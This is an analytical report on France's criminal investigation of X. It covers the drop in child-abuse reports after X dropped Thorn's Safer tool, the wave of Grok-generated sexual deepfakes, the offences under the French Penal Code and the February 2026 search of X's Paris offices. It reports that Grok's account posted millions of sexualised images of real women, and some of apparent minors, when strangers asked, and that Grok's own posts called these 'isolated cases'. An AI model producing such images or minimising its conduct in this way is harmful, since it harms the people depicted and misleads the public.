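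The tool was Safer, from the American nonprofit Thorn. It helps moderators detect, review and report abuse images and text about child sexual exploitation, according to Thorn's *Safer Impact Report 2026* (2026). An X representative had presented the partnership with Thorn to Canadian members of parliament as a way to "enhance our detection capability", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

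Prosecutors say X replaced Safer with an in-house system in 2025. Thorn told NBC News in June that it had ended the Safer contract because X stopped paying its invoices, as Techdirt's *Musk’s ‘Priority #1’ Disaster* recounts. Both accounts can be true, since X may have stopped paying because it was building a replacement. X responded by pointing to its own "safety engineering team", according to Faithwire's *Inside the Fight Against Elon Musk’s X* (2025). Public accounts don't establish whether the new system was ready when the old one stopped, which is what matters for the case.

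### What an 81.4% fall in reports can show

X's reports to NCMEC concerning France fell by 81.4% between June and October 2025, according to prosecutors. Worse detection is an obvious explanation. When EU privacy rules stopped platforms from voluntarily scanning for abuse material in December 2020, NCMEC's reports concerning the EU fell by about 58%, according to its *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). That drop was not evidence of an equal fall in abuse. The same rules don't explain X's drop, because a temporary exemption allowed scanning throughout 2025.

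Some evidence also suggests that the amount of material on X was not falling. NCOSE's *X Must Confront Child Sexual Abuse Material on Platform* (2025) quotes a June 2025 NBC News review of hashtags associated with abuse images, which found that a "trickle" of posts had become a "torrent", much of it from apparently automated accounts. But NBC looked at selected hashtags, not at France, and published before most of the fall in reports took place. If X later removed those automated accounts, both the material and the reports could have dropped.

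Other explanations would be less damaging to X. It might have combined related files or incidents into one report, which NCMEC encourages for viral material. It might have raised its reporting threshold and sent fewer mistaken reports, which would help the police because false positives waste investigators' time, as The Washington Times (2026) noted. Or it might have sent less location data, so that fewer reports counted as French. NCMEC found that some large companies left out essential location data in 2025, according to a statement by Senator Chuck Grassley on Capitol Releases. The eight companies he named include xAI but not X.

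NCMEC warns against using its counts to measure how common abuse is, and its *Data Insights* describes them as "only a level of reporting". The prosecutors gave their percentage without the numbers behind it. A fall from 43 reports to 8 and a fall from 4,300 to 800 are both 81.4%, but the first could easily be chance. It is also unclear whether June was a typical month.

More data could narrow the possibilities. If X's reports fell everywhere around the time it dropped Safer, while those of similar platforms held steady, a detection failure would be the most likely cause. A fall in France alone would suggest a change in location data or in French users' behaviour. Investigators could also run both systems on the same known images and compare how many each catches, which would be much better evidence than any count of reports.

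X does not appear to have responded publicly to the 81.4% figure or published its own count for France. In February 2026, it called the allegations against it "baseless", according to Hendrix, but it was responding to the case as a whole.

### The offences involving images of minors

Under Article 227-23 of the Penal Code, anyone who acquires or keeps a pornographic image or "representation" of a minor faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000. The word "representation" extends the offence to images not made with a camera. Offering, making available or distributing such an image carries the same penalties, which rise to seven years and €100,000 when someone distributes it to the general public over an electronic network.

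Offences involving child sexual abuse images carry up to ten years in prison and a €500,000 fine when committed by an organised group, or a €2.5 million fine for a company. Prosecutors allege an organised group for distribution but not for possession. Unlike with Holocaust denial, companies can be prosecuted for these offences under the ordinary rules, and the offences are serious enough for a judge to authorise a search.

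Prosecutors suspect X of complicity in both offences, which implies that the main offenders are users who kept or shared the images, and that X helped them. Some later descriptions omit this detail. For example, e-Enfance's *Pédocriminalité en ligne, contenus sexuels générés par IA* (2026), which announced that the child-protection association was joining the case as a civil party, listed complicity in possession but simply "distribution", whereas the February statement specifies complicity for both.

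An accomplice must help knowingly, which makes the change of tool harder to use as evidence against X. A platform with weaker detection finds fewer images, so it can more easily deny knowing about any particular one. The unpaid invoices show only that X had stopped paying for one method of finding the images. To use the fall in reports as evidence of complicity, prosecutors would need to show what X's managers knew when they gave up Safer. Staff warnings or poor test results for the new system would help, as would evidence that X noticed its reports collapsing over the summer and did nothing.

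## January 2026: sexual deepfakes made by Grok join the case

In November, prosecutors had begun to examine sexual images of minors that X's users had kept or shared. Late in December, Grok's own account started posting sexual images in very large numbers. Many were altered photos of real women, and some showed children. On 2 January 2026, the Paris prosecutor's office added these images to the case, along with an offence that Parliament had written with AI-generated images in mind.

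### How users got Grok to undress people

Grok has its own account on X, and for a time users could tag it in a post to request or alter a picture (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Someone who saw a woman's photo could tag Grok in a reply and ask for changes to it. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) quotes the prompts "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes". Users needed no technical skill and didn't have to trick the software. Grok then posted the altered picture as another reply, where the woman and anyone else reading the thread could see it.

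People mostly tagged Grok in replies to other people's posts. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European research group AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. The rest included ordinary questions, so these figures don't give the share of altered photos that strangers requested, but they make it unlikely that most people were editing pictures of themselves.

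On 29 December, X gave users a feature for altering photos, according to *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, Newswav's copy of a report in The Independent. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) includes a timeline showing that requests to undress people were already escalating throughout December. The timeline also records a Grok post of 28 December that acknowledged sexualised images of two girls who looked between 12 and 16.

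The surge came on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days that followed, a fourteenfold rise from 311,762 in the nine days before. They link the rise to Musk's posts, but the new feature was only two days old, so the two causes are hard to separate. Musk's posts could help investigators show that he knew what Grok could do with a photo, but a joke about himself is much weaker evidence that he knew what users were doing to other people.

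### How many images, and of whom?

The Times, AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, each tried to measure what Grok's account had posted. Conger and colleagues at the Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by eye. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH analysed a random sample with the help of AI and extrapolated to all the images Grok posted in the period. Bouchaud, of AI Forensics, had Google's Gemini model describe each image and checked 100 of them by hand.

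| Count | Period | Images examined | What it counted | Result | Apparent minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million | No separate figure |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million | 101 sexualised images (0.5%), or about 23,000 in all |
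| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% | 2% looked 18 or younger; 30 images (0.15%) showed girls or young women in minimal attire |

The CCDH's estimate of 3 million is higher than the Times's 1.8 million mostly because the CCDH included men and children. Its estimate for women alone was just under two million, close to the Times figure, though the Times used different data and software. This agreement matters because X could reasonably call the CCDH a hostile source. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but his appeal was still pending in January.

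The figures for children are less certain. Bouchaud's 2% includes children who were fully dressed, so the CCDH's 0.5% is better compared with the 30 images, or 0.15%. Bouchaud's sample also ended just as the surge began. The CCDH's figure of 23,000 is an estimate based on 101 pictures. Because of sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the CCDH judged every age correctly, which is difficult to do from a picture of a teenager.

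Bouchaud found images of children who appeared to be under five. Most of the other examples involved teenagers who had posted photos of themselves and made innocent requests, such as to be shown as a ballerina. Other users then replied with sexual or degrading requests for the same photo, and Grok carried them out.

Several smaller counts circulated in the first days, and they vary enormously:

- The detection company Copyleaks found roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the stream it observed, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.
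- Reuters counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January, as Bitdefender noted.
- Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day, or more than 110 a minute, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).
- The CCDH's total works out at 190 a minute, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* calculated.

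Copyleaks counted only what it could see, and Reuters counted requests of one type during a short window, so neither was estimating the total. The forensics firm Peryton Intelligence put the peak at nearly 200,000 requests on 2 January, according to Firstpost, but the CCDH's estimate implies an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day. A peak can't be lower than the average, so the two must have counted different things, or one of them is wrong. It is safe to say that Grok posted well over a million sexualised images in less than two weeks, but a more exact figure would require X's own records.

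These totals do not measure criminal offences. The CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, according to Particle News' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some users asked Grok to alter their own photos, and some pictures may have shown people who don't exist. The CCDH classified a picture as sexual if it showed someone in swimwear, but a French court might not.

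The counts also don't show how many victims were French. Bouchaud lists French fourth among the languages people used with Grok, after English, Spanish and Portuguese. But a request in French may come from Belgium or Quebec, and its language doesn't reveal the nationality of the woman in the photo. Bouchaud also found pictures of President Macron, Anne Hidalgo, then mayor of Paris, and Manon Aubry, a member of the European Parliament, but doesn't say they were sexual. Prosecutors don't need a national total, since a single image of one identifiable person can be an offence. The totals are more useful as evidence that X and xAI could hardly have missed what was happening.

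### The French response from 2 January

On Friday 2 January, the deputies Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel contacted the Paris prosecutor's office about thousands of sexual deepfakes on X. The office told Politico that it had added the deepfakes to its existing investigation, according to an extract republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A year earlier, the office had taken almost four weeks to confirm that it was investigating X's algorithm, but this time it already had an open case and a team of gendarmes working on it. The complaint was also harder to dismiss as the work of the president's camp, because Delaporte is a Socialist.

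The same day, ministers reported "sexual and sexist" content that they considered "manifestly illegal", according to Reuters' *French ministers report Grok's sex-related content on the X platform to prosecutors* (2026). They sent the report to the prosecutor and the police service Pharos under Article 40, aiming to have X remove the images immediately. They separately asked the media regulator, Arcom, to examine whether X had met its DSA duties to prevent and limit the spread of illegal content. Digital Policy Alert's *Government announced investigation into X over Grok-generated sexist and sexual content* (2026) summarises both steps, but its title is misleading because the decision to investigate belonged to the prosecutor.

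X did not reply to Politico. News reports instead quoted posts by Grok, including one that referred to "isolated cases" of images showing minors in minimal clothing. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes another: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Like the posts about Auschwitz, these are generated text and poor evidence of what the company knew or was doing. The word "isolated" is also hard to reconcile with the CCDH's estimate.

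Musk gave a clearer answer on 3 January, writing that people who made illegal content with Grok would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to AI Forensics. He was treating Grok as a tool and its user as the offender. Under xAI's terms of service, users likewise "own and are responsible for" what the software produces. In saying this, Musk also conceded that some of the output could be illegal.

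Arcom also warned X on 15 January that it was liable if it failed to act on reports of nonconsensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material generated by Grok, according to MLex's *X warned by French media regulator on Grok's sexualized images* (2026). X had to make it easy to flag such content and let people have a human review its decisions. If it did not, those affected could complain to Arcom.

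These duties help someone who has found an image of herself, but they apply only after the image exists. AI Forensics pointed out that a social network normally removes what other people have uploaded, whereas the company behind a chatbot can also block a request before the chatbot makes anything. The European Commission opened its own investigation of Grok under the DSA on 26 January (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

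### The offence of publishing a sexual deepfake

The law of 21 May 2024 on digital safety added Article 226-8-1 to the Penal Code. The article punishes anyone who shares with the public or a third party, by any means, a sexual montage made with a person's words or image without that person's consent. It treats algorithm-generated sexual images or sound the same way if they reproduce the person's image or words. The article took effect on 23 May 2024, so it clearly covers pictures from December 2025, and prosecutors did not have to stretch an older law as they had with X's algorithm.

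A prosecutor must therefore show that someone disclosed the content, that it was sexual, that it reproduced a real person and that the person had not consented. Disclosure to one other person is enough. As with other *délits*, the offender must also have acted intentionally. A woman who posts an ordinary photo on X hasn't agreed to have a sexual version published, so X would gain little by arguing that the originals were already public.

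Article 226-8-1, the newer offence covering sexual deepfakes, can apply even though everyone could see that the pictures came from Grok. Under the older offence in Article 226-8, which covers deepfakes of any kind, AI-generated content is punishable only if its artificial origin is neither obvious nor stated. Article 226-8-1 has no such exception. According to the French Ministry of Justice's *Présentation des dispositions de droit pénal issues de la loi n° 2024-449* (2024), a circular to judges and prosecutors, it applies even to content that is labelled as fake. The older offence mainly targets deception, while the newer one protects people from sexual exposure, which can humiliate them whether or not anyone believes the image is real.

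The word "sexual" will probably cause more argument. The article doesn't define it, and French courts interpret criminal statutes strictly. A picture that shows someone naked or in a sexual act would qualify. A picture of someone in a bikini is a harder case, since many people post beach photos that nobody would call sexual. Prosecutors could reply that the context makes such a picture sexual, because a stranger asked software to strip a clothed woman, often in a suggestive pose, and the result appeared under her own post. That argument seems reasonable for many of the pictures, but it would not make every one of the CCDH's three million images an offence.

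For images of minors, prosecutors can also use Article 227-23, a child-protection offence with heavier penalties. But it requires an image to be "pornographic", apparently a stricter test than the deepfake offence's "sexual", so a picture of a teenager in a bikini might fit the deepfake offence better.

#### Who commits it

The offender is whoever discloses the image, which clearly includes a user who downloads a deepfake and posts it. When a user requests the picture and Grok's account publishes it, the user and the company behind the account could each be said to have disclosed it, and the article doesn't specify which of them is responsible. The article applies cascade liability to the written and broadcast press. Because it covers online services in a separate paragraph, that rule probably doesn't apply to posts on X, but X's lawyers could argue otherwise.

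In February, Beccuau listed "complicité" for the offences involving images of minors but not for sexual deepfakes. Prosecutors may therefore believe that someone at X or xAI committed the deepfake offence directly, rather than as an accomplice to a user, though the list is too brief to be sure. The list also doesn't allege an organised group for the deepfake offence. Hendrix places all the February allegations under "alleged complicity", which blurs the difference between the offences.

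Making a sexual deepfake of an adult without showing it to anyone is not an offence under Article 226-8-1. A bill that 71 deputies signed in May 2026, *Proposition de loi visant à lutter contre la pédocriminalité en ligne* (Martin, Corneloup et al., 2026), would change this by adding the words "design" and "create" to the article. It would also set a prison sentence of up to five years for making or distributing an AI model "manifestly designed" to produce sexual content that people then circulate without the subject's consent. Even this provision might not cover Grok, which xAI built for many other purposes.

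The present limit matters less for pictures that Grok posted on X, because they became public at once, but it matters a great deal for Grok's separate app and website, where users can make images in private. A prosecutor could argue that xAI discloses an image to a third party by delivering it to the user who requested it, but this would be a bold reading of a criminal statute.

#### The penalty is higher online

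In January, the prosecutor's office gave the penalty as two years in prison and a €60,000 fine. That is the maximum for the basic offence, but it rises to three years and €75,000 when someone publishes the content through an online public communication service. Grok posted its replies on X, which is such a service, so the higher maximum applies. The May 2026 requisition confirms this, since the translation that Hendrix published describes the offence as distribution "via an online public communication service".

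The extra year brings the offence up to the three-year threshold for a search without consent, which the basic version doesn't reach. The higher fine hardly matters, since even a company's maximum would be only €375,000.

The penalty is a greater risk for users than for X. According to the circular, a court can also suspend a convicted user's account for up to six months, or up to a year for a repeat offender. X would then have to block the account or face a €75,000 fine. But investigators would first have to identify the user, and they have accused X of failing to supply subscriber information in other cases.

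### What X changed

On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that this significantly reduced the number of images. According to AI Forensics, verified users accounted for 22% of the images Grok made on X before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. It accused X of having "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". Clara Chappaz, France's digital ambassador, also criticised the subscriber-only limit.

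The criticism is fair. An image does the same harm to the person in it whether or not a subscriber requested it, and Article 226-8-1 makes no exception for paying customers. Limiting the function to subscribers may have helped investigators, who can more easily trace someone who has paid by card. But X could have switched the function off while it worked on better filters. Leaving it on for subscribers made it harder for X to claim later that it had done everything it could.

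On 14 January, X said it had taken technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the rule applied to subscribers too. X also announced a location-based block on generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images are illegal, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In France, the reach of this block would depend on how X interpreted the undefined word "sexual". X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity.

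Later tests found an improvement on X. Around half of the images in AI Forensics' December sample showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. The fall can't be entirely due to the measures X announced on the 14th, because the January sampling began the day before. The paid limit may have driven away many of the people making such requests, or X may have introduced filters before announcing them. A week later, The Times found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

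On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget. That is about 29 images, a small number from which to estimate X's removal rate. But X could have found them without user reports, because its own chatbot's account had posted every one.

Grok's app and website remained much less restricted. Wired and AI Forensics had reported on 7 January that people were using them to make fully explicit pictures and videos. After the changes on X, AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, in some cases involving people it suspected were minors. It sent this material to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation whose reports platforms must prioritise. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity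 that tracks abuse images, also found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

Private images of this kind could still matter to the French case. Unlike the deepfake offence, Article 227-23 covers mere possession, and prosecutors already suspected X of complicity in possession. They would have to show that people in France used the app to make such images, and that someone at xAI knowingly helped them.

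IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described a June 2026 report that found sexualised deepfakes still available. One video, made with xAI's image and video generator Grok Imagine and shared on X, showed Ashley St. Clair dancing in a bikini. St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, had sued xAI in January over earlier deepfakes.

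## The search of X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026

On Tuesday 3 February 2026, a month after the investigation was widened to include sexual deepfakes, gendarmes searched X's offices in the 2nd arrondissement of Paris. The same day, the Paris prosecutor's office published a list of seven suspected offences, summoned Musk and Yaccarino for questioning, and announced that it was leaving X. Parliament had created one of the seven offences to target drug and weapons markets on the dark web, and French judges were already investigating the same offence in the case of Telegram's founder.

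### Who searched, and what they could find

The Paris prosecutor's office said in a press release that its cybercrime section and the gendarmes of UNCyber carried out the search, with Europol, the EU's police agency, present (Parquet de Paris, 2026). In its own statement, reprinted in Eurasia Review's *Europol Supports French Investigation Into Alleged Criminal Activity Linked To Platform X*, Europol said that its European Cybercrime Centre was providing expertise and had sent one analyst to Paris. Agence Europe's *Europol supports French authorities in investigation against social network X* (2026) says the aim was to analyse Grok's algorithms, which the reprinted statement doesn't mention. EU law leaves searches to national authorities, so the analyst could advise the gendarmes but not search anything. Headlines about a raid by "French police and Europol" therefore overstate Europol's role.

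Beccuau did not say whether X had consented to the search. X's angry response makes consent unlikely, so the gendarmes probably had an order from the judge of liberties and detention. Under Article 76 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, such an order must state the suspected offence, the address and why the facts make a search necessary, or it is void. If X challenges the search, its lawyers will probably start with that order, which neither side has published.

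No one has published a list of what the gendarmes took. Officers must inventory and seal whatever they seize, but the inventory goes into the secret case file. *Raid on X's French Offices and Summons of Elon Musk* (2026), an article by the French law firm DDG, says the search was meant to secure data on moderation, technical information about the recommendation algorithms, material on Grok, and internal documents about who made decisions. It cites no source for this. The list plausibly describes what investigators wanted, but it isn't evidence that they found any of it.

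The search was more likely to turn up correspondence than the source code of a recommendation system, because the Paris office handles sales and policy, while X's engineers and main servers are abroad. French staff deal with advertisers, ministries and regulators, and have to ask colleagues abroad for answers. Their messages might show when X's managers learned of the ministers' complaints about Grok, who decided how to respond, and what anyone told the French director before he publicly defended the algorithm in January 2025. A few such emails could be more useful than the code for proving offences that depend on knowledge or intent.

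French law also lets officers use a computer on the premises to reach data stored on another system. If they already know that the data is abroad, they must respect any conditions in international agreements. The main agreement, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, allows this kind of access to non-public data only with the consent of someone entitled to disclose it. X would presumably have refused consent, and no public evidence shows that the gendarmes tried to reach data this way.

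X also had plenty of warning. When prosecutors brought in the gendarmes in July 2025, *Paris prosecutors ask police to join investigation of Musk’s X* (2025), a Reuters report in Dawn, mentioned that searches were possible. Almost seven months passed before one took place. That delay makes it less likely that the gendarmes found anything damaging about the algorithm, but it matters less for evidence about the deepfakes, which were only weeks old.

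### The seven suspected offences

The list brought together offences that prosecutors had added over the previous year:

| Suspected offence | Maximum prison term | When it entered the case |
|---|---|---|
| Complicity in possessing sexual images of minors | 5 years | November 2025 |
| Complicity in distributing such images, as an organised group | 10 years | November 2025 |
| Publishing sexual deepfakes | 3 years (online) | January 2026 |
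| Denying crimes against humanity | 1 year | November 2025 |
| Fraudulently extracting data from a computer system, as an organised group | 10 years | July 2025 |
| Distorting the operation of a computer system, as an organised group | 10 years | Alleged in the first complaint, January 2025; announced by prosecutors in July |
| Running an illicit online platform, as an organised group | 10 years | First announced in February 2026 |

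Six of the seven meet the three-year minimum for a search without consent, and one would have been enough.

English versions of the list contain some misleading translations. Deutsche Welle's *France: Police raid X offices in Paris, summon Elon Musk* (2026) and JURIST's *France prosecutors search platform X offices for alleged cybercrimes* both translate the deepfake offence as "defamation of a person's image". Defamation means damaging someone's reputation, which the French offence doesn't require. JURIST also called the voluntary interviews "open hearings" and expected X's employees to appear in court, when investigators had only asked to question them.

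Hendrix leaves the last offence on the list out of his summary of the February allegations, and Beccuau did not explain what X had done to bring it into the case.

### Running an illicit online platform

Article 323-3-2 of the Penal Code dates from January 2023. It began as *Amendement no 771*, in which the deputies Belhamiti, Lebec and colleagues (2022) proposed punishing the operators of illegal online markets as well as the buyers and sellers. Until then, prosecutors could only treat an operator as an accomplice to each sale. According to organised-crime prosecutors cited by the deputies, this forced investigating judges to take on every transaction on a site. A separate offence would let them start with the platform and open other cases for the most important sales.

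Mullenex (2026) explains in *Article 323-3-2 of the French Criminal Code* that prosecutors must prove two things to establish the offence. First, the platform's operator either admits only people who conceal their connection, as dark-web markets do, or has failed in certain legal duties. These duties include keeping data that can identify users, publishing reports on moderation, giving people a way to flag illegal content, and telling the authorities about suspected serious crimes. Second, the operator knowingly allows people to deal in products, content or services that are manifestly illegal to sell, offer, acquire or possess.

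Parliament has twice widened the offence. A 2024 law extended it to online platforms in general, and a law of June 2025 tied it to three articles of the DSA. The second law also raised the maximum penalty from five years in prison and a €150,000 fine to seven years and €500,000. For an organised group, the maximum is now ten years and €1 million, or €5 million for a company. A court could apply the 2025 changes only to conduct after 15 June 2025, so prosecutors relying on a breach of the DSA would have to show that it happened after that date.

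The deputies who signed the amendment said that it would protect platforms acting in good faith and would not catch a site merely because some illegal offers appeared there, if that was not the site's purpose. X could quote this in its defence. But the offence as drafted doesn't require a platform to have an illegal purpose. The deputies included such a test for payment intermediaries, whose "sole or main" purpose must be to carry out, hide or help illegal deals, so a court might conclude that they deliberately left it out for platforms. The signatories included Éric Bothorel, whose complaint started the X case, and Aurore Bergé, who later reported Grok's posts about Auschwitz as a minister. Their whole parliamentary group supported the amendment, though, so this is more a coincidence than a sign that anyone had X in mind.

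X might also challenge the 2023 law itself, because France did not notify the European Commission of it. EU countries must notify the Commission of draft rules that specifically target online services, and in *CIA Security* (1996) the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts must refuse to apply a technical rule that a state should have notified but didn't. Mullenex thinks this argument has "a genuine prospect of success", although an investigating judge has already rejected it and declined to refer the question to the Court of Justice. Electron Libre raises a broader conflict with the EU rules that limit a platform's liability for its users. That conflict is limited, because those rules do not protect a host that knows about illegal content and leaves it up, and the French offence also requires knowledge.

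### The case against Telegram's founder

The best-known use of Article 323-3-2 is against Pavel Durov of Telegram. French officers arrested him at Le Bourget airport on 24 August 2024 at the request of two investigating judges, who placed him under formal investigation four days later. He denies the suspected offences, which include complicity in running a platform that allowed illicit transactions and complicity in spreading sexual images of minors. Telegram's failure to answer requests from French investigators was also central to the case, which makes it more similar to the X case.

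Durov was initially barred from leaving France. When judges first questioned him, in December 2024, he acknowledged that criminals were increasingly using Telegram and promised stronger moderation. By July 2025, the judges had relaxed the travel ban to let him spend up to two weeks at a time in the United Arab Emirates, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Telegram’s Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* (2025), an AFP report. His lawyers had asked the Paris court of appeal to throw out the case and challenged its constitutionality.

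The investigation was still open almost two years after the arrest. Judges questioned Durov for a fourth time in July 2026, for more than six hours, according to *Французские следователи опять допросили Дурова* (2026) in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета. His lawyers said afterwards that the investigators still had no evidence to support the accusations. Defence lawyers usually say this, and the file is secret, but no court has yet endorsed the prosecutors' use of the offence either. Mullenex found no successful prosecution of a platform under the article as of March 2026. The Telegram case therefore shows that French judges will investigate a platform's founder for this offence, but not that a prosecution can succeed.

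### How well the offence fits X

Anyone can open X in an ordinary browser, so prosecutors cannot use the dark-web version of the offence. They must show that X breached one of the listed duties. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 does not establish such a breach, because it concerned the blue checkmarks, the advertising database and researchers' access to data, which all fall under other articles of the DSA.

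X's failure to give investigators subscriber information looks more promising, but refusing to hand over data is different from failing to keep it. The sharp fall in X's reports of abuse images raises a similar problem. The DSA requires a platform that becomes aware of suspected crimes threatening someone's life or safety to tell the authorities. If X's weaker detection missed the images, X had nothing to report. Prosecutors would do better to find cases that moderators saw and did not pass on, or user complaints that X had no working system to receive.

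They must then identify the illegal dealings. Sexual images of minors are the obvious candidate, since even possessing them is illegal. A user who sold such images through X would fit the article well if X knew and did nothing. A user who posted them for free would be harder to fit, because the article refers to *cession*, a transfer that need not involve payment, but the deputies' explanation is about buyers and sellers. Beccuau's original wording, "administration d'une plateforme en ligne illicite" (running an illicit online platform), left this open. In May, her office changed it to running a platform "to enable illicit transactions", in the translation Hendrix published, which suggests that prosecutors have transactions in mind.

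Grok's deepfakes are the worst fit, because when Grok made an image for a user, X and xAI supplied the content themselves rather than giving two other people a place to trade it. Possessing a sexual deepfake of an adult is also not an offence in France.

On the public evidence, this is among the weakest of the seven allegations. Telegram's channels were easier to compare with a market. Prosecutors may have added the offence because of material they haven't disclosed, or because it lets them investigate how X is run without first tying its managers to particular users. Deputies created the offence partly to give investigators stronger powers, but prosecutors already had those powers through the organised-group computer offences.

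### The summonses and the office's departure from X

Musk and Yaccarino were summoned to voluntary interviews in Paris on 20 April, which Musk did not attend. X employees were summoned to appear as witnesses between 20 and 24 April. As a suspect in a voluntary interview, Musk could have left at any time, but French law lets officers keep a witness for as long as the questioning requires, up to four hours.

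Beccuau wrote that the interviews would let the two executives explain their position and any compliance measures they planned. She called the investigation "constructive" at this stage and said its ultimate goal was to ensure that X complied with French law where it operated in France.

Her office announced the search on X, in what it said would be its final message there, and told followers to find it on LinkedIn and Instagram. A public body has good reason not to rely on a suspect's network to reach the public, but announcing the departure during the search was a mistake because it made a decision about communications look like part of the case. The human rights association LDH, which had complained about Grok's Holocaust denial, was campaigning for such departures. LDH's *Perquisition dans les locaux de X* (2026) welcomed the search as a step against hate speech, called X a "plateforme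 d'extrême droite" (far-right platform), and urged politicians, public institutions and the media to leave en masse. Nothing suggests that the prosecutors coordinated with LDH, but they made it easier for X to say that they had taken a side.

### X's response and the reactions of others

Early in the day, X's lawyer in France, Kami Haeri, told the Associated Press that he had no comment, according to an AP report published by PBS. X then published a long statement, most of which appears in Cyber Daily's *Paris X office raided by French police, Musk summoned for questioning* (2026). X said it was disappointed but not surprised, called the search "staged", and argued that the publicity proved it was "an abusive act of law enforcement theater" with political goals.

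X also accused prosecutors of pressuring its senior managers in the United States by targeting a French company and employees "who are not the focus of this investigation". It said prosecutors had ignored X's right to defend itself and the usual procedures for obtaining evidence under international treaties. X called the allegations "baseless" and said the investigation distorted French law, bypassed due process and endangered free speech. It said it would not be intimidated and would defend its own rights and those of its users.

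X's statement began by describing the case as one about "alleged manipulation of algorithms and purported fraudulent data extraction", according to TRT World. Prosecutors had shown less public evidence for these two offences than for the other five. The quoted passages do not specifically address Holocaust denial, deepfakes or images of children. X's general denial covers those allegations too, but its free-speech argument is much harder to make about images of undressed children.

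Musk called the search "a political attack" within an hour of X's statement. Two hours later, the French foreign ministry replied on X that "Investigating child sexual abuse material isn't controversial" (Scott, 2026, *The Paris Raid on X*). The ministry was as selective as X had been, since it mentioned only the alleged offence that nobody would defend. It would have done better to stay silent, because prosecutors were accused of acting for the government and a government ministry was now answering for them.

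Yaccarino called the case "a political vendetta against Americans", according to The European Conservative's *Police Raid on X Paris Offices*. The same article reports a warning from Sarah Rogers, an American under secretary of state, that making platforms criminally liable for what users post could end up "unmaking the internet". Her warning applies far better to the allegations about images that users shared than to those about Grok, whose posts came from the company's own account. Bothorel was pleased that his complaint was "yielding results", but this was premature because a search shows only that investigators are looking for evidence.

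Durov, himself a suspect, wrote that France alone was "criminally persecuting" every social network that allows its users a degree of freedom, and named Telegram, TikTok and X, according to LexisNexis' *X hits back after France summons Elon Musk*. The claim that France is alone is doubtful, since a Brazilian judge had opened a criminal inquiry into Musk in 2024. Durov's list also undermines Yaccarino's complaint, because Telegram and TikTok are not American in origin. If prosecutors are pursuing them too, hostility to Americans is a poor explanation.

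### Did prosecutors bypass the proper procedure?

The gendarmes searched an office in Paris, and a state doesn't need another state's permission to search premises on its own territory, even if the owner is foreign. This weakens X's complaint about treaties. The complaint would be strong if French officers had tried to search X's headquarters or copy files from its American servers, because states normally ask each other for help with evidence of that kind. The United States later refused to help in this case. But treaties on legal assistance generally add to a country's domestic powers instead of replacing them. American courts have taken a similar view in civil cases. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court allowed litigants to demand evidence from French companies without first using the international treaty on the subject.

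The complaint also leaves out that prosecutors tried a less intrusive method before the search. In July 2025 they asked X for its algorithm, and X refused. X can fairly reply that this request did not go through a treaty either, and that a company shouldn't face a search merely for asserting a legal right. The search would be open to challenge if prosecutors had used it to punish X for refusing, but their new allegations about deepfakes gave them a separate reason to look for evidence.

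French officers may search any place where they expect to find evidence, including the premises of someone they don't suspect, so it doesn't matter legally that the French employees were "not the focus". Summoning the staff as witnesses is consistent with X's description of them. They were still under pressure, because they had to answer questions about decisions probably made by people in another country, who could stay away.

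X has a stronger objection to the publicity. French investigations are secret, but Article 11 of the Code of Criminal Procedure lets a prosecutor release objective information to correct rumours or serve another public interest. A search of a major network's offices would have leaked within hours, so a short announcement was reasonable. The prosecutor's office published it on X while the search was still under way, along with the news that it was leaving the platform. This was somewhat theatrical, but it doesn't affect whether the judge had grounds to authorise the search.

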